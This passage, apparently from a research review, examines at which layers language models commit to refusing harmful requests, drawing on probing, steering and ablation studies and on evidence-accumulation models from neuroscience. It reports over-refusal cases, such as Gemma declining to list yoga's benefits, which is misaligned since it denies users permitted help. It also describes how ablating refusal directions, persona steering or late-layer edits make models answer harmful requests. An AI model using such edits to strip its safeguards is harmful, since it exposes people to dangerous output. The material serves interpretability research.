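Howard and colleagues trained the harm probe on 10,583 harmful prompts and tested it on 982 others. The refusal probe predicted the reply the model gives when it always takes the most likely token, and it did about equally well on six other models. They applied the lens to 17 refusals that the model had already written, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" ranked first in none of them at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22, and in all 17 by layer 23. The word that starts the refusal itself, such as "cannot", ranked first in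 10 at layer 22 and in 15 at the last layer.

The refusal probe succeeded at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, so the lens result does not show that Qwen2.5-7B decides to refuse at layer 22. The lens result comes from a later position, after the model has written "I'm". All 28 layers had finished processing the end of the prompt before layer 0 started on the reply. Howard and colleagues also looked only at prompts that ended in a refusal, and selecting on the outcome can make an early sign look more decisive than it is. They acknowledge that the lens result does not identify a causal decision point.

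A model can also refuse without using the word "sorry". Howard and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model refuses when it always picks the most likely token, and sampled replies at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced the share of replies with a standard refusal opening from 72.5% to 47.3%, but coherent replies that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, so most of the change was in how the model refused. Tracking "sorry" through the layers would miss many of these refusals.

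A probe trained to predict refusals can also end up detecting their wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. By its own labels, Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of his 784 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. He trained linear probes on the state at the last token of the prompt to tell the refusals from the wrong answers. The best one used the last layer and reached an AUROC of 0.944.

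Kazei then passed the probe's direction through the model's output matrix to see which tokens scored highest. The top ten were all forms of the word "as". Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins this kind of refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", so the probe was mostly detecting the opening words the model was about to write.

Steering supported this reading. Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and shifted the model's internal state along the probe's direction by slightly less than the state's own length. The share of replies with a typical refusal opening rose from 10% to 97%, but only 30% of the full replies were refusals. In the rest, the model began as if to decline and then answered. Writing a refusal opening for the model, without changing its internal states, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction appears to select the first word,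 and the rest of the reply follows from that word and the question.

Kazei did not test whether this holds for refusals of harmful requests, but results from Howard and colleagues suggest something similar. On JailbreakBench, the smallest of their three sets of test prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". When refusals are this uniform, predicting a refusal is almost the same task as predicting its first words, so a high AUROC could reflect either one.

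### What else a probe can pick up

Whether a refusal appears readable also depends on how powerful the probe is. If each internal state is a vector of d numbers, a linear probe can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as d + 1 states, unless the states are arranged in a special way. Kazei had 549 refusals and wrong answers, and Qwen3-1.7B's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so a linear probe on the full vectors could have fitted even random labels perfectly. He reduced each vector to 16 numbers and measured accuracy only on questions the probe had not seen in training. More powerful probes, such as small neural networks, can compute things the model has not yet computed, like the product of a and b in the six-layer example.

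John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which studied probes for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

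A probe that scored 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 7 points, and much of its success could come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks were much less selective than linear probes of about the same accuracy.

Studies of refusal often use a simpler control, shuffling the labels among the prompts. With shuffled labels, Howard and colleagues' harm probe fell to an AUROC of 0.497, and Weng and colleagues' probes fell to near chance. This control rules out some errors, such as information leaking from the training prompts into the test, but it doesn't rule out a probe that responds to vocabulary. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything about the prompts, including their words, so a probe that only detected the word "kill" could do well on the real labels and still drop to chance on the shuffled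 ones.

Vocabulary may explain much of what probes can read in the earliest layers. Howard and colleagues' probe could tell kinds of harm apart at layer 0, where a single round of attention can do little more than collect words from the prompt. The choice of prompts can make this problem worse. *HARC* (2026), a method for strengthening refusals, derives its harmfulness direction from 300 prompts in a collection of harmful instructions and 300 from a general chat dataset, and two such sets can differ in style and subject as well as in harm. One remedy, used in *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, is to have a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning.

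Another check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the prompt. In Kazei's study, all 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. Text features alone could identify whether a question was about that later period with at least 94% accuracy, so a probe meant to detect refusals might only have been detecting dates. To rule this out, Kazei compared the refusals with wrong answers about the same period. The probe was still 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best text-based classifier. Over all the questions, its lead was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

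A probe that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Kazei trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct, then tested them across three sets of questions without retraining. Llama's probe kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, but the advantage collapsed for Qwen and Gemma. Zhao and colleagues' harm classifier did better on new material. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past the model's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

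### From "readable" to "decided"

People often go from "the refusal is readable at layer k" to "the model has decided to refuse by layer k". Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A reader can predict a label from the state after layer k, on prompts that it was not trained on.
2. The label is the model's refusal, and not the harmfulness of the request or the wording of the reply.
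3. The later layers use the information that the reader found.
4. If the outcome can be predicted after layer k, nothing that happens later can change it.

A careful experiment can establish that a probe predicts its label on new prompts, but whether that label is really a refusal depends on the study. At layer 7 of gpt-oss-20b, the probes classified requests rather than refusals. Experimenters can fix this by training probes on what the model did and including enough of its mistakes.

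Only an intervention can show that later layers use the information. Kazei trained another probe on the same part of Qwen3-1.7B, but before the vector's final rescaling. This probe was just as accurate, but steering along its direction had about half the effect. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* likewise found that the refusal direction in GPT-OSS-120B was the easiest of three directions to read but unreliable for steering.

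Even if the first three premises are true, the argument fails, because being able to predict an outcome doesn't mean that nothing can change it. A probe estimates

$$\Pr\left(Y = \text{refusal} \mid h^{(k)}\right)$$

over ordinary runs. Commitment depends on how often $Y_\pi$ differs from Y when someone edits the run, and ordinary runs don't contain that information.

Suppose we build a second version of the six-layer network without the veto in layer 6. Ordinary prompts never contain the veto feature, so the two versions have the same internal states and outputs on all of them, and no probe or lens applied to those prompts can distinguish the two. But if we add the veto feature after layer 5, the original network switches from refusing to complying, while the second version still refuses. For a perturbation class that contains flips of s and the veto feature, the commitment point is therefore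 layer 6 in the original and layer 5 in the second version.

In real models, the outcome can change after the end of the prompt even without an edit, because the software still has to sample the reply's tokens. Howard and colleagues sampled ten replies at temperature 2 to prompts that each model refuses when it always picks the most likely token. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. The state at the end of the prompt was the same for all ten replies, so a probe there would have made the same prediction each time.

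Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested the effect of later layers directly. They used a version of Llama-3-8B that saves computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. A linear probe at layer 16 of 32 separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the harmful side of the probe's boundary at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. Li and Harris then changed whether the model ran or skipped a single later layer while it processed the prompt. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into compliance, and in one, running a layer that the model had skipped turned compliance into a refusal. Another 170 refusals did not change, though they could still have changed under a different kind of edit.

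## Which interventions change a refusal, and at which layers

Most experiments that edit a model's internal states to change its refusals build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. In each model, they computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction for every layer and every template token after the request, then kept the direction that changed refusals most reliably with the fewest side effects.

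Removing that one direction made the models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga for physical health, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

These results don't show at which layer the model commits to refusing. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position at once, which shows that refusals depend on it but not at which layers or positions. They added it at only one layer, but they had chosen that layer partly because adding the direction there produced refusals. They also left open what the direction represents, suggesting that it might be something like "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that this caution was justified.

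The effect of removing a refusal direction also depends on the method. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared two methods in OLMo-3-7B. Building the removal into the model's weights reduced refusals on a set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. Removing the direction from the states leaving layer 16 instead changed the answers to 50 of 100 such requests, 33 from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. The net change, a rise in the refusal rate from 62% to 78%, therefore understates the effect. All 50 new answers were coherent, and removing random directions at the same layer changed none.

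### Several directions with a shared core

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

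Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate above 90% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the replies they produced. The direction for requests that assume the model has a body produced replies stressing that it is not human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

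The paper explains this with sparse features. The categories share a small core of features, and each adds others specific to a topic or a style of refusing. Removing directions showed the differences between categories more clearly. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction changed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed pool of prompts, but removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together changed 81%. So if removing a direction at some layer has no effect, the experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction rather than the wrong layer.

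### Restoring refusals in Sarvam-30B

Sarvam-30B handles English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 128 feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. Kompella and Mahajan wanted to know where in the network this gap arises.

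It doesn't seem to arise from a failure to detect harm. At layer 11, the harmful-versus-harmless direction in English had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the directions in five Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan therefore took harmful prompts in those languages that the model had answered, and tried to restore the refusal by adding the harm direction at each step of generation. The results depended strongly on the layer:

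| Layer steered | Refusals restored |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 14 | 29% |

In a separate run at layer 10, the same strength of steering restored 65% of the refusals, with a confidence interval of 50% to 78%. The differences among layers 5, 8 and 10 may be noise, but the drop after layer 10 is too large to dismiss as noise. In the separate layer 10 run, the steering was fairly specific to harm. It made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts, and a random direction of the same length restored only about 13% of the refusals.

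Steering along the harm direction restored refusals, but steering along the difference between the model's states when it refused and when it complied did so in at most one of five attempts. That difference separated the two outcomes well, but it was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer.

Kompella and Mahajan also added the harm direction during a single forward pass and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the remaining layers. The addition raised it by 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, but at layer 18 it was 1.31 lower than without steering. They describe the effect as fading within about two layers, although most of it remained after two layers. They conclude that the model builds up a refusal as it generates text, rather than converting detected harm into a refusal in one pass.

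The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Without steering, the refusal token's log-probability at the last layer was about −38, so it had practically no chance of being the next token in either case. A single injection might still have slightly changed the chain of thought, and so the eventual answer, without making a refusal word likely at that step. Repeated injections have more ways to change the answer, because their effects can build up through attention and the generated tokens.

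### One causal window closes while another stays open

Kompella and Mahajan interpret the drop beyond layers 11 and 12 as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying there, but their experiments on the last layer are evidence against this.

They first estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the refusal token's logit. Nearly all of the net effect came from layer 18, where the feed-forward part pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it almost as hard (−8.9). They then weakened or strengthened these parts:

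| Change at layer 18 | Refusals restored | Perplexity, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Feed-forward output doubled | 50% (six prompts, degraded text) | 2.16 |
| Output of the expert that every token uses tripled | 0% | 23.7 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a value near 1 means the edit did little general damage. Halving the attention output kept this value near 1, and the edited model refused only one of 35 harmless prompts.

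This edit came six layers after the supposed commitment point and still reversed more than half of the compliant answers. If the perturbation class includes both steering along the harm direction and halving late attention, compliance is not committed by layer 12, or by any layer before the last. Even for steering alone, a commitment point at layer 12 would require a tolerance of nearly 50%. Steering at layer 14 still reversed 29% of answers, about twice the rate for a random direction at layer 10. The sweep does show that the harm direction loses most of its influence after layer 10, much as flipping s in the six-layer network has no effect once layer 5 has used it.

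Part of the drop could also come from the size of the addition relative to the state. Kompella and Mahajan added the same amount at every layer, equal to about 27% of the state's usual length at layer 10. States usually lengthen with depth, so the same amount would be a smaller relative change at layer 14.

Both edits were applied throughout generation, which makes their effects harder to attribute to particular layers. The edit at the later layers may have worked by changing the chain of thought early in generation, so that the lower layers were processing different text by the time the model reached its answer. That would still show that compliance was reversible, but not that it remains undecided until layer 18 within a single forward pass.

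Parts of the late layers also oppose each other in Qwen3-30B-A3B, as they do in Sarvam. When Qwen was run without a chain of thought, the same method showed a feed-forward part at layer 47 pushing towards refusal and an attention part at layer 40 pushing against it by the same amount.

### Adding harmful content and taking it away

An outcome can be easier to change in one direction than in the other. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tested this with pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. It transferred internal states from one request's run into the other's, then measured how far this shifted the model's internal state along the refusal direction just before the reply. This shift might not have changed the model's actual reply.

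In Llama-3.1-8B, the test used 36 pairs of borderline requests, which the model refused about half the time. At layer 16 of 32, bringing in content from the more harmful request moved the state towards refusal by 0.142. Bringing in content from the less harmful request moved it away from refusal by 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. At layers 8, 12 and 14, bringing in the less harmful content had moved the state away from refusal by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20. In OLMo-3-7B, it still did so at layer 16. The paper concludes that Llama commits to refusing before layer 16 and OLMo at that layer or later.

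It summarises the imbalance between the two kinds of transfer with an asymmetry score:

$$A = \frac{|\text{adding harm}| - |\text{removing harm}|}{|\text{adding harm}| + |\text{removing harm}|}$$

For Llama at layer 16, the score was (0.142 − 0.014)/(0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82, so almost all of the effect came from adding harm. At layer 12, the score was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, so removing harm had the larger effect in both models. However, the confidence interval for Llama's score there includes zero, and the two models' scores aren't clearly different. The contrast at layer 16 therefore reflects the layer tested more than any general one-way tendency in Llama.

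The two models also differ in what content affects a refusal. The paper identified a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, and limited the transfer to the k most important of them. It then calculated

$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of the transfer limited to } k \text{ directions}}{\text{effect of the full transfer}}$$

In OLMo, 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so broader moral content added nothing. The paper calls this harm-keyed routing. In Llama at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Editing general moral content might therefore change a refusal in Llama but barely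 affect one in OLMo. The OLMo results come from 42 pairs, and a direct comparison did not show a statistically clear difference between the results for refusal and judgement.

Another study of the same Llama model found an edit after layer 16 that undoes its refusals, which suggests that they are not yet fixed at that layer.

### A compliant persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a "compliant persona" direction by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's states under instructions to be forthcoming with its states under instructions to be evasive. Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Llama's refusals therefore count as committed by layer 16 only if the interventions considered exclude this kind of edit.

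To find where the persona has its effect, Zhong and Li kept the steering at layer 20 and removed the persona direction again at various layers. They labelled a reply harmful if it was not a refusal and at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged it:

| Condition | Refused | Labelled harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
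| ... and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| ... and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ... and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| ... and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| ... and a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the model computes a refusal earlier and that the persona blocks its expression in a late window around layers 20 to 22. The start of that window follows from the experiment's design, since removal at layer 18 comes before steering adds the persona and removal at layer 20 cancels it immediately. The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative. Removal at layer 24 still restored half of the refusals, so much of the persona's effect had not yet passed into the rest of the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering reduced refusals from 69% to 32%. Removing the persona at layer 22 raised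 them to 76%, but removing it at layer 24 raised them to only 38%.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction to counteract the persona. In Llama, this restored 43% of refusals at layer 22 but only 3% at layer 14, which they take as further evidence that the persona blocks refusal in later layers. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret, though, because adding the direction that early may have made the model fail in some other way. Their classifiers labelled 96% of those replies harmful, but a separate judge scored the amount of harmful information in each reply from 0 to 3, and the average was 0.01.

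"Persona" can also refer to different directions. Zhong and Li's persona direction pointed slightly away from refusal in Llama, with a cosine similarity of −0.18. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured the direction that a role-play prompt adds to the internal states. In Llama, this direction pointed largely the same way as refusal, with a similarity of +0.65. In two Falcon models that aren't transformers, the similarity was −0.30. A result about one persona direction may therefore not hold for another.

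### A causal band in an audio model

The audio models that Foo and Lee studied combine a speech encoder with a text model that has already had safety training. Their experiments remove a harmful-versus-harmless direction at one layer at a time, at all token positions, and record the change in the refusal margin G. For harmful spoken requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, whose text model has 28 layers, the changes were:

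| Where they removed the direction | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Connection between the audio encoder and the text model | −0.01 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26. Foo and Lee call layers 14 to 26 a causal band, which they say shows where the margin depends on the direction, not where the model computes a refusal.

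The running sum in the residual stream helps to explain why these can differ. Let $w_k$ be the amount that layer k writes along the direction r, with $w_0$ the amount in the embedding. After layer l, the stream contains

$$c_l = \sum_{k=0}^{l} w_k$$

Removing the direction after layer l sets this sum to zero, but later layers can still add to it. Removal may have little effect at an early layer, because the sum is still small or because later layers write the same information again. It may also have little effect at a late layer, because other parts of the network have already used the direction to raise the logits of refusal words. The effect therefore peaks at a layer in between, even if nothing in particular happens at that layer.

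The size of the effect depended partly on how Foo and Lee chose their harmless prompts. They had generated these from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. When they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Layer 16 still mattered far more than layer 8, where the change was −0.03.

A large change in the margin also doesn't guarantee a different answer. Removing the direction lowered G by similar amounts in four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA2.5. The starting margins probably explain part of this difference. Qwen2.5-Omni began at 6.85, so a drop of 7.10 would take its average just below zero. Ultravox began at 13.12, so a drop of 7.69 would leave it at about 5.4, still favouring refusal. These subtractions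 are only a rough guide because the figures come from separate runs, but they show why a study of commitment has to report how often the outcome changed as well as how far the margin moved.

### Single attention heads

An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which separately moves information between positions. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether any single head controls over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless task. Their examples include requests to translate a sentence that mentions something dangerous, or to judge its sentiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced one head's output at the final token with its output from a prompt the model had not refused.

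The most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, each changed 3 of 49 over-refusals, or 6.1%. None of the 15 heads tested changed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests. Ten cases are too few to establish much, since a head that changes one refusal in four would still change none of ten about 6% of the time.

Steering the whole of layer 30 reduced over-refusals from 55% to about 18%, so the small numbers above don't mean that the refusals were already fixed. Maskey and colleagues infer that many heads in several layers contribute to the outcome, so changing one leaves most of the signal intact. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the most important head supplies 11.7% of what the attention heads write specifically towards refusal just before the reply, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%.

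Training can change which components most affect refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse using different methods. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the component with the largest effect was an attention head at layer 30, which worked against refusal. When the examples included reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, it was the feed-forward part of layer 31, which promoted refusal. In all three model families they tested, patching had its greatest effects in late layers, but how the effect changed across the earlier layers depended on the training method. A layer that matters in one model may therefore not matter in another, even if both started from the same weights.

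### How a layer sweep can mislead

A layer sweep repeats one intervention at each layer to find the depth at which its effect changes. That depth may not be the moment of decision. *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment* ran a sweep on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 Small (an early model with no refusal training), swapping residual-stream states between runs. Swaps had almost no effect on the output before 62–71% of the network's depth, but flipped it from there onwards. The paper calls this sharp change a "causal commitment transition".

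What the transition means depends on which token positions the experimenters swapped, which the paper's abstract doesn't specify. Swapping the states at every position would reproduce the other run's output at any layer, including the first. The early swaps did almost nothing, so they must have left some important positions unchanged. Most likely, the experimenters swapped only the last position, which is a common choice.

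Suppose the six-layer network has two positions, the last word of the request and a template marker after it. Layer 2 computes s at the request, layer 4 copies it to the marker, and layer 5 turns it into a refusal or an answer there. We then swap states between a harmful and a harmless prompt, which have opposite values of s:

| Swap after layer | Request position only | Marker only | Both positions |
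|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changes the outcome | no effect | changes the outcome |
| 2 | changes the outcome | no effect | changes the outcome |
| 3 | changes the outcome | no effect | changes the outcome |
| 4 | no effect | changes the outcome | changes the outcome |
| 5 | no effect | changes the outcome | changes the outcome |
| 6 | no effect | changes the outcome | changes the outcome |

A sweep over the marker alone would show a sharp transition at layer 4, or 67% of the network's depth. Layer 4 only moves s from another position to the last one, so the transition shows when s arrives there. The network has already computed s at layer 2, and s doesn't affect the refusal margin until layer 5.

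"Commitment" is also a strange name for what happens in the layers after the transition. Commitment requires permitted edits to stop working, but swaps at the last position can still change the outcome right up to the output. The transition does show that from this depth onwards, the state at the swapped position is enough to produce the other run's answer.

An edit can push a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Tripling part of Sarvam's feed-forward output is a clear example. To reduce this risk, Foo and Lee restored each state to its original length after removing a direction, and when they added the direction, they moved the state by the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts.

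A push of fixed length can cause the opposite problem in late layers. The raw persona vector that Zhong and Li computed for Llama had a length of 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 after the last layer. A push of length 5 would be about the size of the natural difference at layer 20 but only 8% of the difference after the last layer. A sweep that used this push at every layer could show a weaker effect in later layers even if the model remained equally sensitive to differences of natural size.

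**Incoherent output.** If an experimenter counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, an edit that merely breaks the model will look like a success. For gpt-oss-20b, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing one direction eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The best direction that left the text readable changed 4%. Zhong and Li's experiment on Llama labeled replies as refusals, harmful answers or neither. Persona steering stopped nearly all refusals, but more than half of the replies were neither.

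Redundancy and compensation can both hide the effect of an edit at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 8 alone changed the margin by only −0.10, but removing it at layers 8 to 15 changed it by −6.01. Foo and Lee suggest that later layers may restore the direction after a single removal. But they also point out that layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so it could account for most of the joint result. Repeating the test on layers 8 to 13 would separate the two explanations better, because those layers lie outside the causal band.

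## Commitment in models of evidence accumulation and in neural recordings

Neuroscientists who study simple choices have a model in which commitment is an explicit event. In a typical experiment, a person or an animal perceives a noisy stimulus and picks one of two answers. The best-known stimulus is a field of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move randomly, and the viewer judges the direction of the drift. The percentage that drift together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. *Decision-Making and Consciousness*, a textbook chapter, defines a decision as a commitment based on evidence, prior knowledge and expected outcomes, and adds that the commitment is provisional.

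### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence adds up until the total reaches a bound, which ends deliberation and determines the choice. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of such models in traffic research, give the standard equation. With s for the size of the noise, it is

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here x is the running total of evidence, v is the drift (the average evidence per unit of time) and dW is a random step with mean 0 and variance dt. The total starts at 0, and the bounds are at +a and −a. Suppose the dots drift to the right and v is positive, so +a is the correct bound.

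The model's accuracy follows from how much each small step favours one answer. If leftward motion has a drift of −v, a step dx shifts the log-odds of "right" over "left" by 2v dx/s². Adding up the steps gives log-odds of 2vx/s², assuming that both directions were equally likely at the start. The log-odds therefore depend only on the current total, and not on how or when x got there. At the upper bound they are 2va/s², so the probability of reaching the correct bound is

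$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2va/s^2}}$$

The mean decision time T follows from the same quantities. Noise averages out to zero, so the average total at the end is vT. It is also aP − a(1 − P), because every run ends at one of the two bounds. Setting these equal gives

$$T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right)$$

With s = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Drift v | Bound a | Log-odds at the bound | Probability correct | Mean decision time |
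|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.762 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 1.928 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.924 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

Doubling the bound cuts errors from about 12% to 2%, but decisions take two and a half times as long. The first row's log-odds of 2 match the threshold that Zhang and colleagues set for a language model's preferred answer, though this doesn't mean that a transformer accumulates evidence in the same way. The third row shows that a bound represents a fixed amount of accumulated evidence rather than a fixed level of certainty, since the same bound gives less reliable answers when the motion is weaker. In the last row there is no evidence, but noise alone still carries the total to a bound, which some researchers use to explain spontaneous movements.

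In the basic model the bounds are absorbing, so x stays at a bound once it gets there and later evidence has no effect. The choice is then committed relative to a perturbation class that contains only changes to the stimulus. A strong enough burst of contrary motion could reverse the choice before x reaches a bound, but no burst could do so afterwards. An edit that reset x directly would still work.

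The time between the start of a stimulus and a response includes non-decision time, which the brain needs to process the stimulus before accumulation starts and to begin a movement after accumulation ends. The response therefore comes after the accumulated evidence reaches the bound.

Some versions of the model add a leak, so that old evidence fades:

$$dx = \left(v - \frac{x}{\tau}\right)dt + s\,dW$$

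Evidence that arrived a time Δ ago then keeps only $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$ of its original weight. With τ = 300 ms, evidence from 300 ms ago keeps about 37%.

Experimenters can tell these versions apart by measuring the evidence kernel, the weight that evidence arriving at each moment has on the final choice. They divide each trial into short intervals, record how far the stimulus happened to favour right in each one, and fit

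$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{left})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j k_j e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the evidence in interval j and the weights $k_j$ form the kernel. An accumulator with neither a leak nor bounds gives a flat kernel. A leak makes the kernel rise towards the end of the stimulus. Absorbing bounds make it fall, because on more and more trials the choice has already been made.

### Commitment before the evidence ends

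In many experiments the experimenter sets how long the stimulus lasts, and researchers used to assume that subjects commit when it ends. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008), in *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, tested this assumption with two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots for between 80 and 1,500 ms and, after a go signal, reported the direction of motion with an eye movement.

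If a monkey added up all the evidence, its sensitivity would grow with the square root of the viewing time. The monkeys' sensitivity grew at about this rate up to roughly 420 ms, then more slowly. Either a leak or a bound could explain the slowdown, and both models fitted the accuracy data well. However, the leak model predicts that late evidence affects the choice more than early evidence, and the bound model predicts the reverse.

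Kiani and colleagues first looked at 1,811 zero-coherence trials that lasted more than 700 ms. The stimuli had no overall direction, but by chance each favoured left or right at particular moments. Early fluctuations influenced the monkeys' choices more than late ones, as the bounded model predicts.

They then varied the stimulus within trials. In 18,017 trials with one monkey, they raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points for 200 ms at a random moment. Over all trials, this pulse shifted choices as much as a constant 1.3% coherence would have. In trials of at least 700 ms, pulses in the third and fourth quarters of the range of start times had effects equivalent to only 0.2% and −0.1% coherence, each with a standard error of 0.4%. The monkey therefore seems to have committed on most long trials while useful evidence was still arriving.

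This is good evidence against a leak as the main explanation, but weaker evidence for a sudden commitment on each trial, because a monkey that gradually paid less attention would also produce a falling kernel. The experiment measured an average over many trials, so it could not show when the monkey committed on any one of them.

### Changes of mind

A choice can change after the accumulated evidence reaches a bound. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had three people judge the direction of moving dots and report it by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it set off towards one target and curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and they improved all three participants' accuracy.

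Resulaj and colleagues use non-decision time, which they estimated at 300 to 400 ms, to explain how people could correct themselves without seeing anything more. The brain was still processing the last few hundred milliseconds of motion when people made their first choice, so this information came too late to affect that choice but could still lead them to reverse it.

The stimuli support this explanation. Over all trials, random fluctuations in the dots just before the movement had little effect on the first choice, but when people changed their minds, those late fluctuations tended to favour the final choice. That would be surprising if people were only reconsidering old evidence or correcting a movement error.

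In the best-fitting model, accumulation continues after the first bound until the total reaches a second, change-of-mind bound or a deadline passes. The distance from the first bound to the second was between one and two times the first bound's height. For example, with v = s = a = 1 and a distance of 1.5, a person who first chose right at x = 1 would switch at x = −0.5, when the log-odds had moved from 2 in favour of right to 1 in favour of left. A simpler model, in which people used all the remaining evidence and then chose the likelier direction, predicted too many changes of mind.

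Whether a bound is final may depend on the task. In a second experiment, Resulaj and colleagues had participants start moving on a beep. They fitted a model in which a choice could change only if it had not reached a bound before the movement. They thought this reasonable because the participants no longer chose when to respond.

Other experiments have found changes of mind under different conditions. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* found them on a minority of trials in four new participants. The patients in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* changed course in about 10% of trials, although they were under no time pressure. The stimulus stayed on the screen, so they could also use new evidence.

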